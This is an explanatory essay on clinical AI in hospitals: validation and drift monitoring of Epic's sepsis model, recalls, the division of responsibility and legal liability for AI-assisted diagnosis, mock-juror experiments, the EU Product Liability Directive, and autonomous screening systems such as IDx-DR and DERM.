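Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

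| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and the researchers found no sign that it worked unusually badly for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity. But one hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

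The last row also matters. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that time. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The software contributes nothing to these patients' care, though doctors may recognise many of them without help because they arrive already ill.

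The number of false alarms also remains high. Staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. This leads to alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings because so many are false.

Hospitals often try to reduce the number of alerts by silencing further ones on a patient for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this and calculate that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number. Tuttle and colleagues tested its effect on a sepsis model's accuracy, using 31,951 hospital stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Judged on each prediction, the model had an AUC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one. With an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. An early false alarm can block a later, useful alert. For example, an alert at 8am silences the system until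 4pm, so if the patient develops sepsis at 5pm, the next alert can come at most an hour beforehand. These hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients, which probably made the results worse. Still, a hospital that adds a silencing rule has changed the system and should test it again.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a retrained version 2 of the model silently on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. They found no drift over five and a half months. Depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the alert is failing, even if their patients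 and scores were identical.

A better version helps only where hospitals install it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, Epic counted 731 hospitals in 95 organisations using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. None of these studies shows whether version 2 saves lives.

### From detecting a fault to recalling the product

Correcting a system for everyone takes several steps, and different parties have the power to take them.

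| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Detect drift | The hospital, which has the patients' outcomes; the developer, if it receives data |
| Compare override rates | The hospital across its own wards and sites; a developer or shared body across hospitals |
| Investigate | The hospital and the developer together |
| Change the threshold | The hospital if the product allows it, otherwise the developer |
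| Suspend | The hospital for its own patients; the developer or regulator more widely |
| Notify | The developer, which knows its customers; the regulator |
| Recall | Usually the developer; a regulator can order it |

A hospital can detect drift in two main ways. It can monitor inputs, such as patients' ages or the brightness of images, for changes. This is fast because it doesn't require waiting for confirmed diagnoses. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* tested such methods in simulations with photographs of the retina and found them effective. But a change in inputs doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, as the pandemic alerts showed. A hospital can also compare results with confirmed diagnoses, which is slower and needs many cases. One COVID-19 system described in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*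 had an AUC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, but it varied between 0.66 and 0.74 during that period, so a hospital that checked only the best weeks would have overestimated the system's performance.

Override rates are easier to collect, provided the hospital logs overrides. Suppose clinicians reject 200 of 1,000 alerts, including 60 of the 100 that concern dialysis patients. The override rate is 20% overall, but 60% for dialysis patients and about 16% for everyone else. That difference is a good reason to check how the software handles kidney failure. Liu and Liu treat repeated overrides as a warning signal that should prompt a review, not as proof of a fault. Clinicians may be rejecting good advice, or one ward may be busier than another. Override rates are also little help in finding missed cases, which often produce no alert to reject, so someone has to check a sample of the patients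 the software cleared.

An investigation has to separate these explanations. The hospital has the patient records, but only the developer may know how a proprietary model weighs them. Liu and Liu propose that purchase contracts preserve the hospital's ability to review a vendor-controlled system. They also want the trigger for a review to be set in advance, and a named person outside the team running the system to be able to invoke it. This is a sensible safeguard, because a team that has spent a year installing an alert has a reason to give it more time.

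If the investigation finds too many false alarms, a hospital using Epic's model can raise the alert threshold on its own. If the model ranks patients badly, it needs to be retrained or replaced, and suspending it may be the only safe option until then.

Suspending a system is technically easy, as Michigan showed, but gets harder as staff come to rely on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently for a fair comparison, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. A hospital that wants to be able to stop a system needs another way to do the system's job, such as routine checks by nurses.

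When one hospital pauses the alert, it keeps running everywhere else. Other hospitals can act only if someone tells them about the problem, and the developer is best placed to tell them because it has the list of customers. But the developer also has a commercial reason to treat a complaint as a local problem, so hospitals should be able to report to a regulator as well.

A recall is a correction or removal of a product already on the market. For software, this is often an update or a warning to users rather than a product return. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them had 182 recalls between them, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

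These numbers cover only faults that somebody found and acted on. A device with no recalls may be working well, or nobody may have tested it since launch. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Recalls also work better for clear defects, such as a program that measures a tumour wrongly, than for a sepsis alert that works at one hospital and fails at another. That alert may need to be recalled, given a new threshold or used only at hospitals where it works.

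### How many hospitals check

According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of US hospitals with machine learning in their records said they checked the accuracy of all or most models in 2024, up from 62.6% in 2023. The share that reported checking for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% said they evaluated or monitored models after launch.

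The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a single check a month after launch could count as monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* notes that most of the hospitals that monitored had no continuous drift detection. The amount of AI to monitor has also grown. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025. Hospitals with at least one of 16 listed uses had about nine of them on average.

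Clinicians seem to have little formal role in monitoring deployed systems. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinician oversight after launch. The title overstates this finding, because a project may have had such a mechanism without reporting it, and doctors could presumably still override individual results. But the studies don't describe any regular way for a doctor's observations to lead to changes in the software.

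It is also not always clear who should provide that route. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that most hospitals divide governance of predictive AI among several parties. This brings in more expertise, but each party may assume that another is watching the alert. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls such gaps in responsibility for monitoring and correcting a system an "accountability vacuum" and gives the Epic model as one of four examples.

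### Can one hospital monitor dozens of models?

A common objection is that all this is too much for a single clinical service. A radiology department or a rural hospital has patients to treat and may have no statistician. Even well-resourced academic medical centres struggle to find and manage problems with predictive models, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2024). At some of them, one person decides whether to adopt a model, with no consistent requirement to evaluate it. Hospitals that do want to monitor their models will find little evidence on specific methods, according to *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024).

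The objection is right about the workload. A hospital that checks nine models every month in five patient groups makes 540 comparisons a year. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the monitoring team will investigate about 27 false alarms a year and may develop alert fatigue of its own.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to detect a fall in sensitivity quickly. A hospital needs about 190 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% at the usual level of statistical significance. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 102 between them in five and a half months, so they would need about ten months even if they pooled their cases. All nine hospitals together would need less than a week.

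This is a strong argument for pooling data, and several proposals exist for doing so. Liu and Liu suggest that smaller organisations use shared regional resources and standard documentation, and they see a role for assurance laboratories, which would test health AI for many hospitals. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists has drafted step-by-step guidance on monitoring so that each department does not have to invent its own method. Developers could also do more of the monitoring. EU device law already makes manufacturers responsible for surveillance after sale, and they know their product better than an outside auditor does. But Epic's figures for the first version of its sepsis model looked much better than Michigan's, largely because of how Epic had defined sepsis, so a developer that monitors its own product should not be the only one to choose the measure of success.

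Pooling can also hide a local fault. If sensitivity fell by ten percentage points at only the two smallest hospitals in that study, the combined figure for all nine would fall by less than 0.2 points. A shared service would do better to group similar hospitals, such as small rural ones from many regions, and still report each site's results separately. It would also need a contact at each hospital, because once the service identified a failing alert, only the hospital could investigate its patients' care and switch the alert off that day. A hospital that can't spare anyone for this has a good reason to run fewer models.

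## Who answers for an AI-assisted diagnosis

When a diagnosis is found to be wrong, the patient, the hospital and perhaps a court will ask who is responsible. "Responsible" has several meanings, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The table applies the four that matter for diagnosis to a case in which software and a radiologist both miss a lung cancer.

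| Sense | What it takes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Having the job and contributing to the result | The software scored the scan, and the radiologist read it |
| Answering for it | A real choice and the ability to foresee the consequences, so that others can fairly ask for reasons | The radiologist for her reading, the hospital for the time it gave her |
| Being blamed | All of that, plus falling short of the care owed to others | Perhaps nobody, if the cancer was barely visible |
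| Paying | Whatever the law requires, sometimes without any fault | The hospital, its insurer or the developer |

Software can do the task but nothing else in the table. Porter and colleagues point out that it cannot choose to act differently and that no legal system treats it as a person.

A named party must answer for a diagnosis and have the power to correct it. Assigning blame or paying damages doesn't guarantee either. A family can win damages from an insurer while the software continues to read scans with its fault uncorrected. Hospitals often fail to separate these matters, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. In one deployment the paper reviews, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 that went undiagnosed.

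### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI can leave nobody responsible at all. The argument, which goes back to Andreas Matthias in 2004, runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she could have known how the thing that caused it would behave.
2. Neither the developer, the hospital nor the clinician could have known exactly what a learned model would do with this patient's scan.
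3. So no human is responsible.
4. The software isn't responsible either, because guilt, shame and punishment mean nothing to it.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, accept the fourth step but reject the argument, because doctors act under uncertainty all the time. An oncologist can't know whether a drug will work on a particular tumour. If the patient dies, we ask whether what she knew about the odds justified prescribing it. We can ask the same about a radiologist who relied on software.

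Their reply shows that the argument depends on an ambiguity in "known". If "known" means predicted exactly, the first premise is false in medicine, since that premise would also excuse the oncologist. If it means knowing the risk, the second premise is usually false. A developer that has tested its model knows roughly how often it misses a cancer, and a hospital can ask for that figure. A hospital that never asked can't plead ignorance, because the premise concerns what it *could* have known.

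Some harms are nobody's fault. Suppose the developer honestly reported that its software misses one cancer in ten, the hospital confirmed this on its own patients, and then the software and a careful radiologist both missed a patient's cancer. Sparrow and Hatherley compare such cases to an allergic reaction that nobody could have anticipated. The hospital can still explain what happened, and an insurer can pay compensation.

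A harder problem for medicine is what Porter and colleagues call "many hands". A cancer might be missed because the developer chose a slightly high threshold, the hospital skipped a test after replacing its scanners, and the radiologist had 12 seconds per image. Each contributed, and each can blame the others. Responsibility exists, but it is hard to divide, and people tend to give most of it to whoever was closest to the patient.

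### The clinician as crumple zone

A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of a system she barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A "liability sink" is the legal counterpart, a person who bears the liability because she is the easiest to sue. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company.

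Clinicians are in a similar position when a hospital relies on them to catch the software's errors. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to people assuming that the human operator controls the technology.

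Porter and colleagues offer criteria for judging whether a duty is fair before anything goes wrong. The duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. The radiologist with 12 seconds per chest X-ray has a clear duty to catch the software's errors, but too little time to fulfil it. If she misses a faint nodule for lack of time, the hospital that set her schedule deserves more of the blame than she does.

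One cited study proposes limiting hospitals to tools that present information without making recommendations, at least until product liability law changes. That would protect clinicians, but patients would lose a considerable benefit. In the German screening study, alerts recommending a second look helped radiologists find up to 204 cancers.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that a clinician must answer for the choice of treatment, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. In their October 2026 commentary, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI already matches or exceeds doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that good care often departs from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".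 They also argue that a doctor who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

This supports a clinician's control over treatment more than over diagnosis, as does the case of the frail patient whose doctor cancels a biopsy. Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in its outcome. Their position therefore does not justify putting a doctor's name on every AI output in a hospital.

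The claim that accountability improves decisions is less well supported. In the experiment that varied what physicians read about responsibility, those told they were fully responsible did no better than the control group. Being personally accountable can also distort a doctor's judgement, depending on which mistakes she expects to be punished for.

### Following or overriding the AI

Suppose software flags a possible brain bleed on a scan that looks normal to the radiologist. She can follow the advice and order more tests, or override it and send the patient home.

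| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | The patient gets treatment, and nobody sues | The patient has needless tests |
| She overrides it | The patient may suffer brain damage, and the record shows a correct warning | The patient avoids needless tests, and probably nobody notices |

A clinician who overrides an AI flag gains nothing if she is right and could be sued if she is wrong. If she follows the flag, she faces little legal risk even when it is false, because most of the burden falls on the patient and whoever pays for the tests.

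Following the AI is riskier for a physician when it misses an abnormality. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* considers a physician in Japan who suspects an abnormality but drops the finding because the AI shows none. A 2018 notice from Japan's health ministry treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for the diagnosis with the physician, so she would have to answer for dropping a correct finding.

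*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts broadly agree that a doctor can be liable for negligently accepting a flawed recommendation from an assistive AI tool. She could also be liable, in their view, for ignoring an accurate tool if using it becomes part of the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would do.

Under negligence law, a clinician's liability depends in principle on whether her decision was reasonable when she made it. Some rules make liability depend on the outcome instead. The Shenzhen hospital described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* makes a clinician liable for any harm that results from overriding a correct AI recommendation. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong, the hospital holds a review that may divide the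 liability between them. A clinician there who is unsure has a personal reason to accept the AI's recommendation, even if the evidence slightly favours overriding it.

A short calculation shows how this leads to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves. Let $p$ be the radiologist's estimate, after looking at the scan, that the flagged bleed is real. Let $M$ be the cost of wrongly dismissing the flag and $F$ the cost of wrongly following it. She should follow the flag if

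$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{F}{M+F}.$$

Suppose a missed bleed is 19 times as bad for patients as needless tests. A clinician should then order tests whenever the chance of a bleed exceeds 5%. If fear of a lawsuit makes her treat a missed bleed as 99 times as bad, she will order tests whenever the chance exceeds 1%. Patients whose chance of a bleed is between 1% and 5% will then have tests that do more harm than good on average.

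### What mock jurors decided

Since few real cases exist, researchers have tested these incentives with invented ones. A team from Brown University and other institutions published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In it, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results.

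| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct AI warning counted against the radiologist in both the bleed and cancer cases. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not reliably protect them. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the bleed case. The smaller differences in the cancer case could be due to chance, since each group had only about 136 people.

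Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes the lead author, Michael Bernstein, who suspects that people often think of AI as magic and expect it to get everything right. Telling jurors about its errors would correct this, but it may also mislead them. A flag that is right half the time is a strong warning, about four times as reliable as the sepsis alerts at Michigan. Jurors who hear that half the flags are false may underestimate how much reason a flag gives a radiologist to look again.

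The same group later tested, in a study of 282 people, whether the order of work matters when the AI flags a brain bleed and the radiologist finds nothing. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only after the flag, compared with 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after. The German mammography viewer also requires a first reading before any alert, so a safeguard against automation bias may also protect radiologists in court. A second reading takes time, though, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

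These experiments cover failed overrides but leave out cases in which the radiologist was right to disagree, because those don't lead to trials. Participants also judged a short written story, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate.

### Does AI support make a decision look reasonable?

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues examined advice about treatment. They repeated a US experiment from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a doctor consulted the hospital's AI and chose a chemotherapy dose. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made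 the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing rows with the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. US adults rated either dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. German physicians rated the non-standard dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it, but the difference for the standard dose could be due to chance. The physicians' ratings matter because physicians advise the court in Germany.

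Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of liability need not stop doctors from following AI. Participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable, since all the averages are above the midpoint. The result is less reassuring for contestability, because it suggests that a doctor who departs from the AI has more to justify than one who reaches the same decision with its support.

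### Blaming the hospital

AI can increase the blame people place on hospitals too. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes a 2026 study by Choi and colleagues in which participants held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when a human doctor alone had caused the same injury.

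This is compatible with the Johns Hopkins finding that people see doctors as more liable than health systems. Choi and colleagues compared events with and without AI, whereas the Johns Hopkins researchers compared the parties involved in an event, so AI can raise the hospital's share of the blame while the doctor still carries more of it.

The second study varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Participants held the hospital less responsible, and were less likely to complain, when the doctor actively combined the AI's input with their own assessment. In the other versions, the AI did most of the work under light supervision or produced a result for the doctor to review. Choi and colleagues suggest that hospitals may benefit from *presenting* AI as part of a collaborative process. A hospital could do that without giving its doctors more time, and would then attract less blame for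 a system that was no easier to correct.

### Who can be named, and with what power

The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as Dennstädt and colleagues quote it. A hospital that names a radiologist but gives her no time for oversight could itself be in breach for failing to support her. A company or hospital that fails in its duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fine goes to the state, so an injured patient would still need a separate claim.

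The Act doesn't define the competence it requires of human overseers. Laux (2023) noted this about the draft in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, and the final text doesn't list any qualifications either. Laux also distinguishes people who can influence a decision as it is made from those who review it afterwards, for example by checking logs. A hospital needs both, since a radiologist sees too few cases to notice a pattern of errors, and an auditor who finds one is too late to help many of the patients affected. Like the other high-risk rules, the duty to assign overseers will not apply to AI medical devices until August 2028.

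In England, two NHS standards already require a clinical safety officer for health software, one at the manufacturer (DCB0129) and one at each organisation that deploys it (DCB0160). Each officer is a registered clinician trained in risk management who oversees a log of hazards, such as the software failing to mark a tumour, and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable. When a fault affects many hospitals, staff at each one can therefore report it to a named colleague, who has a counterpart at the manufacturer.

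Senior management, not the safety officer, authorises the system's use, and the officer doesn't rule on individual diagnoses. A patient who thinks her scan was misread needs a radiologist to look at it again. If the second reading shows that the software was wrong, the safety officer has to find out whether it is also wrong about other patients.

Many hospitals give decisions about AI to a committee, which can include doctors, engineers and lawyers and may have the power to approve a system, change its threshold or suspend it. But according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, little is known about how accountability works inside healthcare institutions. A committee would be easier to hold to account if one member had to reply to complaints by a fixed date and could suspend a system between meetings.

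### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes who may have to pay. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI and cloud software. A patient who sues under it must show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it has no case law yet.

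A developer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence if the defect was within the developer's control and came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This could cover some cases of drift. A hospital that substantially modifies a system on its own, perhaps by retraining it, could become liable as a manufacturer.

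Proving a defect in a learned model is difficult for a patient, so the Directive helps her in two ways. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume some things in her favour unless the developer disproves them:

- It presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
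- It presumes that the defect caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that what she alleges is likely.

The Directive's preamble mentions machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity.

Suppose the developer's records show that an update cut the software's sensitivity for small tumours from 85% to 60%. Out of 100 such tumours, the new version misses 40, and the old one would have missed 15. If the new version misses every tumour the old one missed, the update accounts for 25 of the 40 misses, or 62.5%. A woman whose small tumour was among the 40 can then say that the update probably caused the miss. She could not say this if sensitivity had fallen only to 80%, because the update would account for just 5 of 20 misses.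 Even in the first case, she would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped her.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so an error is not automatically a defect. Software sold with an accurately stated sensitivity of 90% will miss one cancer in ten while working as described, and the patients whose cancers it misses may have no claim against the developer.

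The Directive weakens one incentive to use clinicians as liability sinks. If a defect and a radiologist's mistake together caused the harm, the radiologist's part does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer may try to recover some of that money from the hospital. The developer also cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was careless, and the European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal that would have eased fault-based claims involving AI.

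*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* proposes strict product liability as the patient's default claim when no clinician reviews an output before it takes effect. Developers, hospitals and others would then divide the cost among themselves.

### Litigation in the United States

American courts have decided little about AI diagnosis so far. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) collected 31 entries from databases of US lawsuits and reported harms. None involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with AI. The entries included ten separate lawsuits, two of them listed twice. Most of these lawsuits challenged insurers that used AI to deny claims or state governments that used it to cut benefits. In several, an insurer relied on a prediction of how quickly an elderly patient would recover and refused to pay for the longer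 care that doctors considered necessary.

In those cases the software's output prevailed over the doctor's judgement, and patients had to go to court to contest it. They show how hard it is to challenge an AI-assisted decision when the organisation that made it benefits financially, but they offer little guidance on how a court would treat a radiologist who missed a cancer. The absence of such cases is weak evidence that doctors are safe from liability, since most malpractice claims end in private settlements and the rest can take years.

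*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This is close to a textbook liability sink, since a contract term the patient never saw helped determine whom the family could sue. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, sees a trend in the other direction, with courts around the country concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

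Doctors are now asking legislators to decide who is liable. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that determine who covers whose losses. In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals and others that require staff to use a particular product to be responsible for the resulting errors, and it wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data.

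The AMA's strongest example is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis that the physician cannot check. Blaming the physician for that error would be unfair and would not prevent the next one. But protection depends heavily on the words "as intended". Developers usually intend a doctor to review the output, so a doctor who accepted it without review might not qualify, and a court would still have to decide how much checking was enough.

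The shield could also leave patients worse off if legislators passed it without other measures. In a case like Alabama's, the doctor would be immune, the licence would protect the developer, and the family might be able to sue only the hospital.

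## Diagnosis with no clinician reviewing the result

An autonomous system's result takes effect before any clinician has looked at it, so nobody can override it in time, and errors have to be caught another way. The patient also has no reviewing clinician to ask why a cancer was missed, as they would if a radiologist had missed it too.

The two autonomous diagnostic systems with the most evidence behind them, one for eyes and one for skin, act without a clinician only when the result is negative. Patients with a positive result go on to a specialist, who can recognise a false alarm, but patients with a false negative go home without that check. Finding these patients is the hardest task for any substitute for clinician override.

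### Eye screening in a family doctor's office

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. It is for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

An operator on the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each retina. One algorithm checks the four images for focus, colour, exposure and coverage, and the operator retakes them if they fail. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and may try three more times. Once the images pass, a second algorithm looks for signs such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines them into a single result. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient needs to see an eye specialist. If it doesn't,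 the patient should be tested again in a year. If the images never pass, the system gives no result.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested this process in 2017 on 900 people at ten US primary care practices. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and specialist readers graded them without seeing the software's results. The readers completed a grading for 852 people:

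| Software's result | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| No result | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

The published sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%), which the researchers adjusted statistically, exclude the 33 people without a result, 10 of whom had disease. Of the 208 people with disease, the process misses 25 (12%) if the clinic sends everyone without a result to a specialist, but 35 (17%) if staff treat "no result" as a negative result.

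The software missed only one of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Most of the people it missed therefore have a good chance of a correct result at the next annual test, if they return for it. But fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

That figure is also the best argument for the system. In earlier studies that used the same grading standard, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Suppose 100 people have the disease, half see an ophthalmologist, and the ophthalmologist finds 73% of cases. About 37 people would get a diagnosis. If all 100 instead had the automated test during a routine visit, about 87 would.

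The developer paid for the trial, and two of the five authors owned shares in the company. But an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the trial ended. The researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes, so disease would probably be rarer in ordinary use and a larger share of positive results would be false.

The University of Iowa (2018) reports that clinical use began at a diabetes clinic there in June 2018. The system is now called LumineticsCore, and Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore® (formerly known as IDx-DR) Pivotal Trial* still presents the 2017 study as the main evidence for it. Newer research uses cheaper equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI* (2024) describes a 626-person trial of an authorised system that its developers had adapted to a handheld camera, which captures less of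 the retina and at lower contrast.

### What the developer's liability covers

Digital Diagnostics has said publicly that it accepts liability for its system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. This is fair to family doctors, most of whom can't read a retinal photograph well enough to check the result. It also gives the company a financial reason to find errors before patients do.

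The promise covers only wrong results from a system that the clinic uses as intended. If staff test someone who already has a diagnosis of retinopathy, or never pass on a positive result, the clinic will probably be liable for the harm. Even when the system is used correctly, it is hard to sue over a missed case, since software that misses cases at its stated rate may not count as defective.

The promise doesn't cover diseases the system was not designed to detect. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them, presumably for other reasons. A specialist might have noticed all 11.

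Nor does compensation for lost sight correct a result in time, and a patient who never learns of the error doesn't get even that.

### Skin lesions in England

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions in people whose family doctors have referred them urgently for suspected cancer. Staff photograph the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens. The software assigns it to one of seven categories, choosing the most serious if it detects features of several. If it classifies the lesion as benign, the patient can leave the urgent queue, with advice to return if the lesion changes. A dermatologist reviews the other cases.

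*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 hospital trusts in South East England are adopting DERM from autumn 2026, extending it to another 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts in England already used it.

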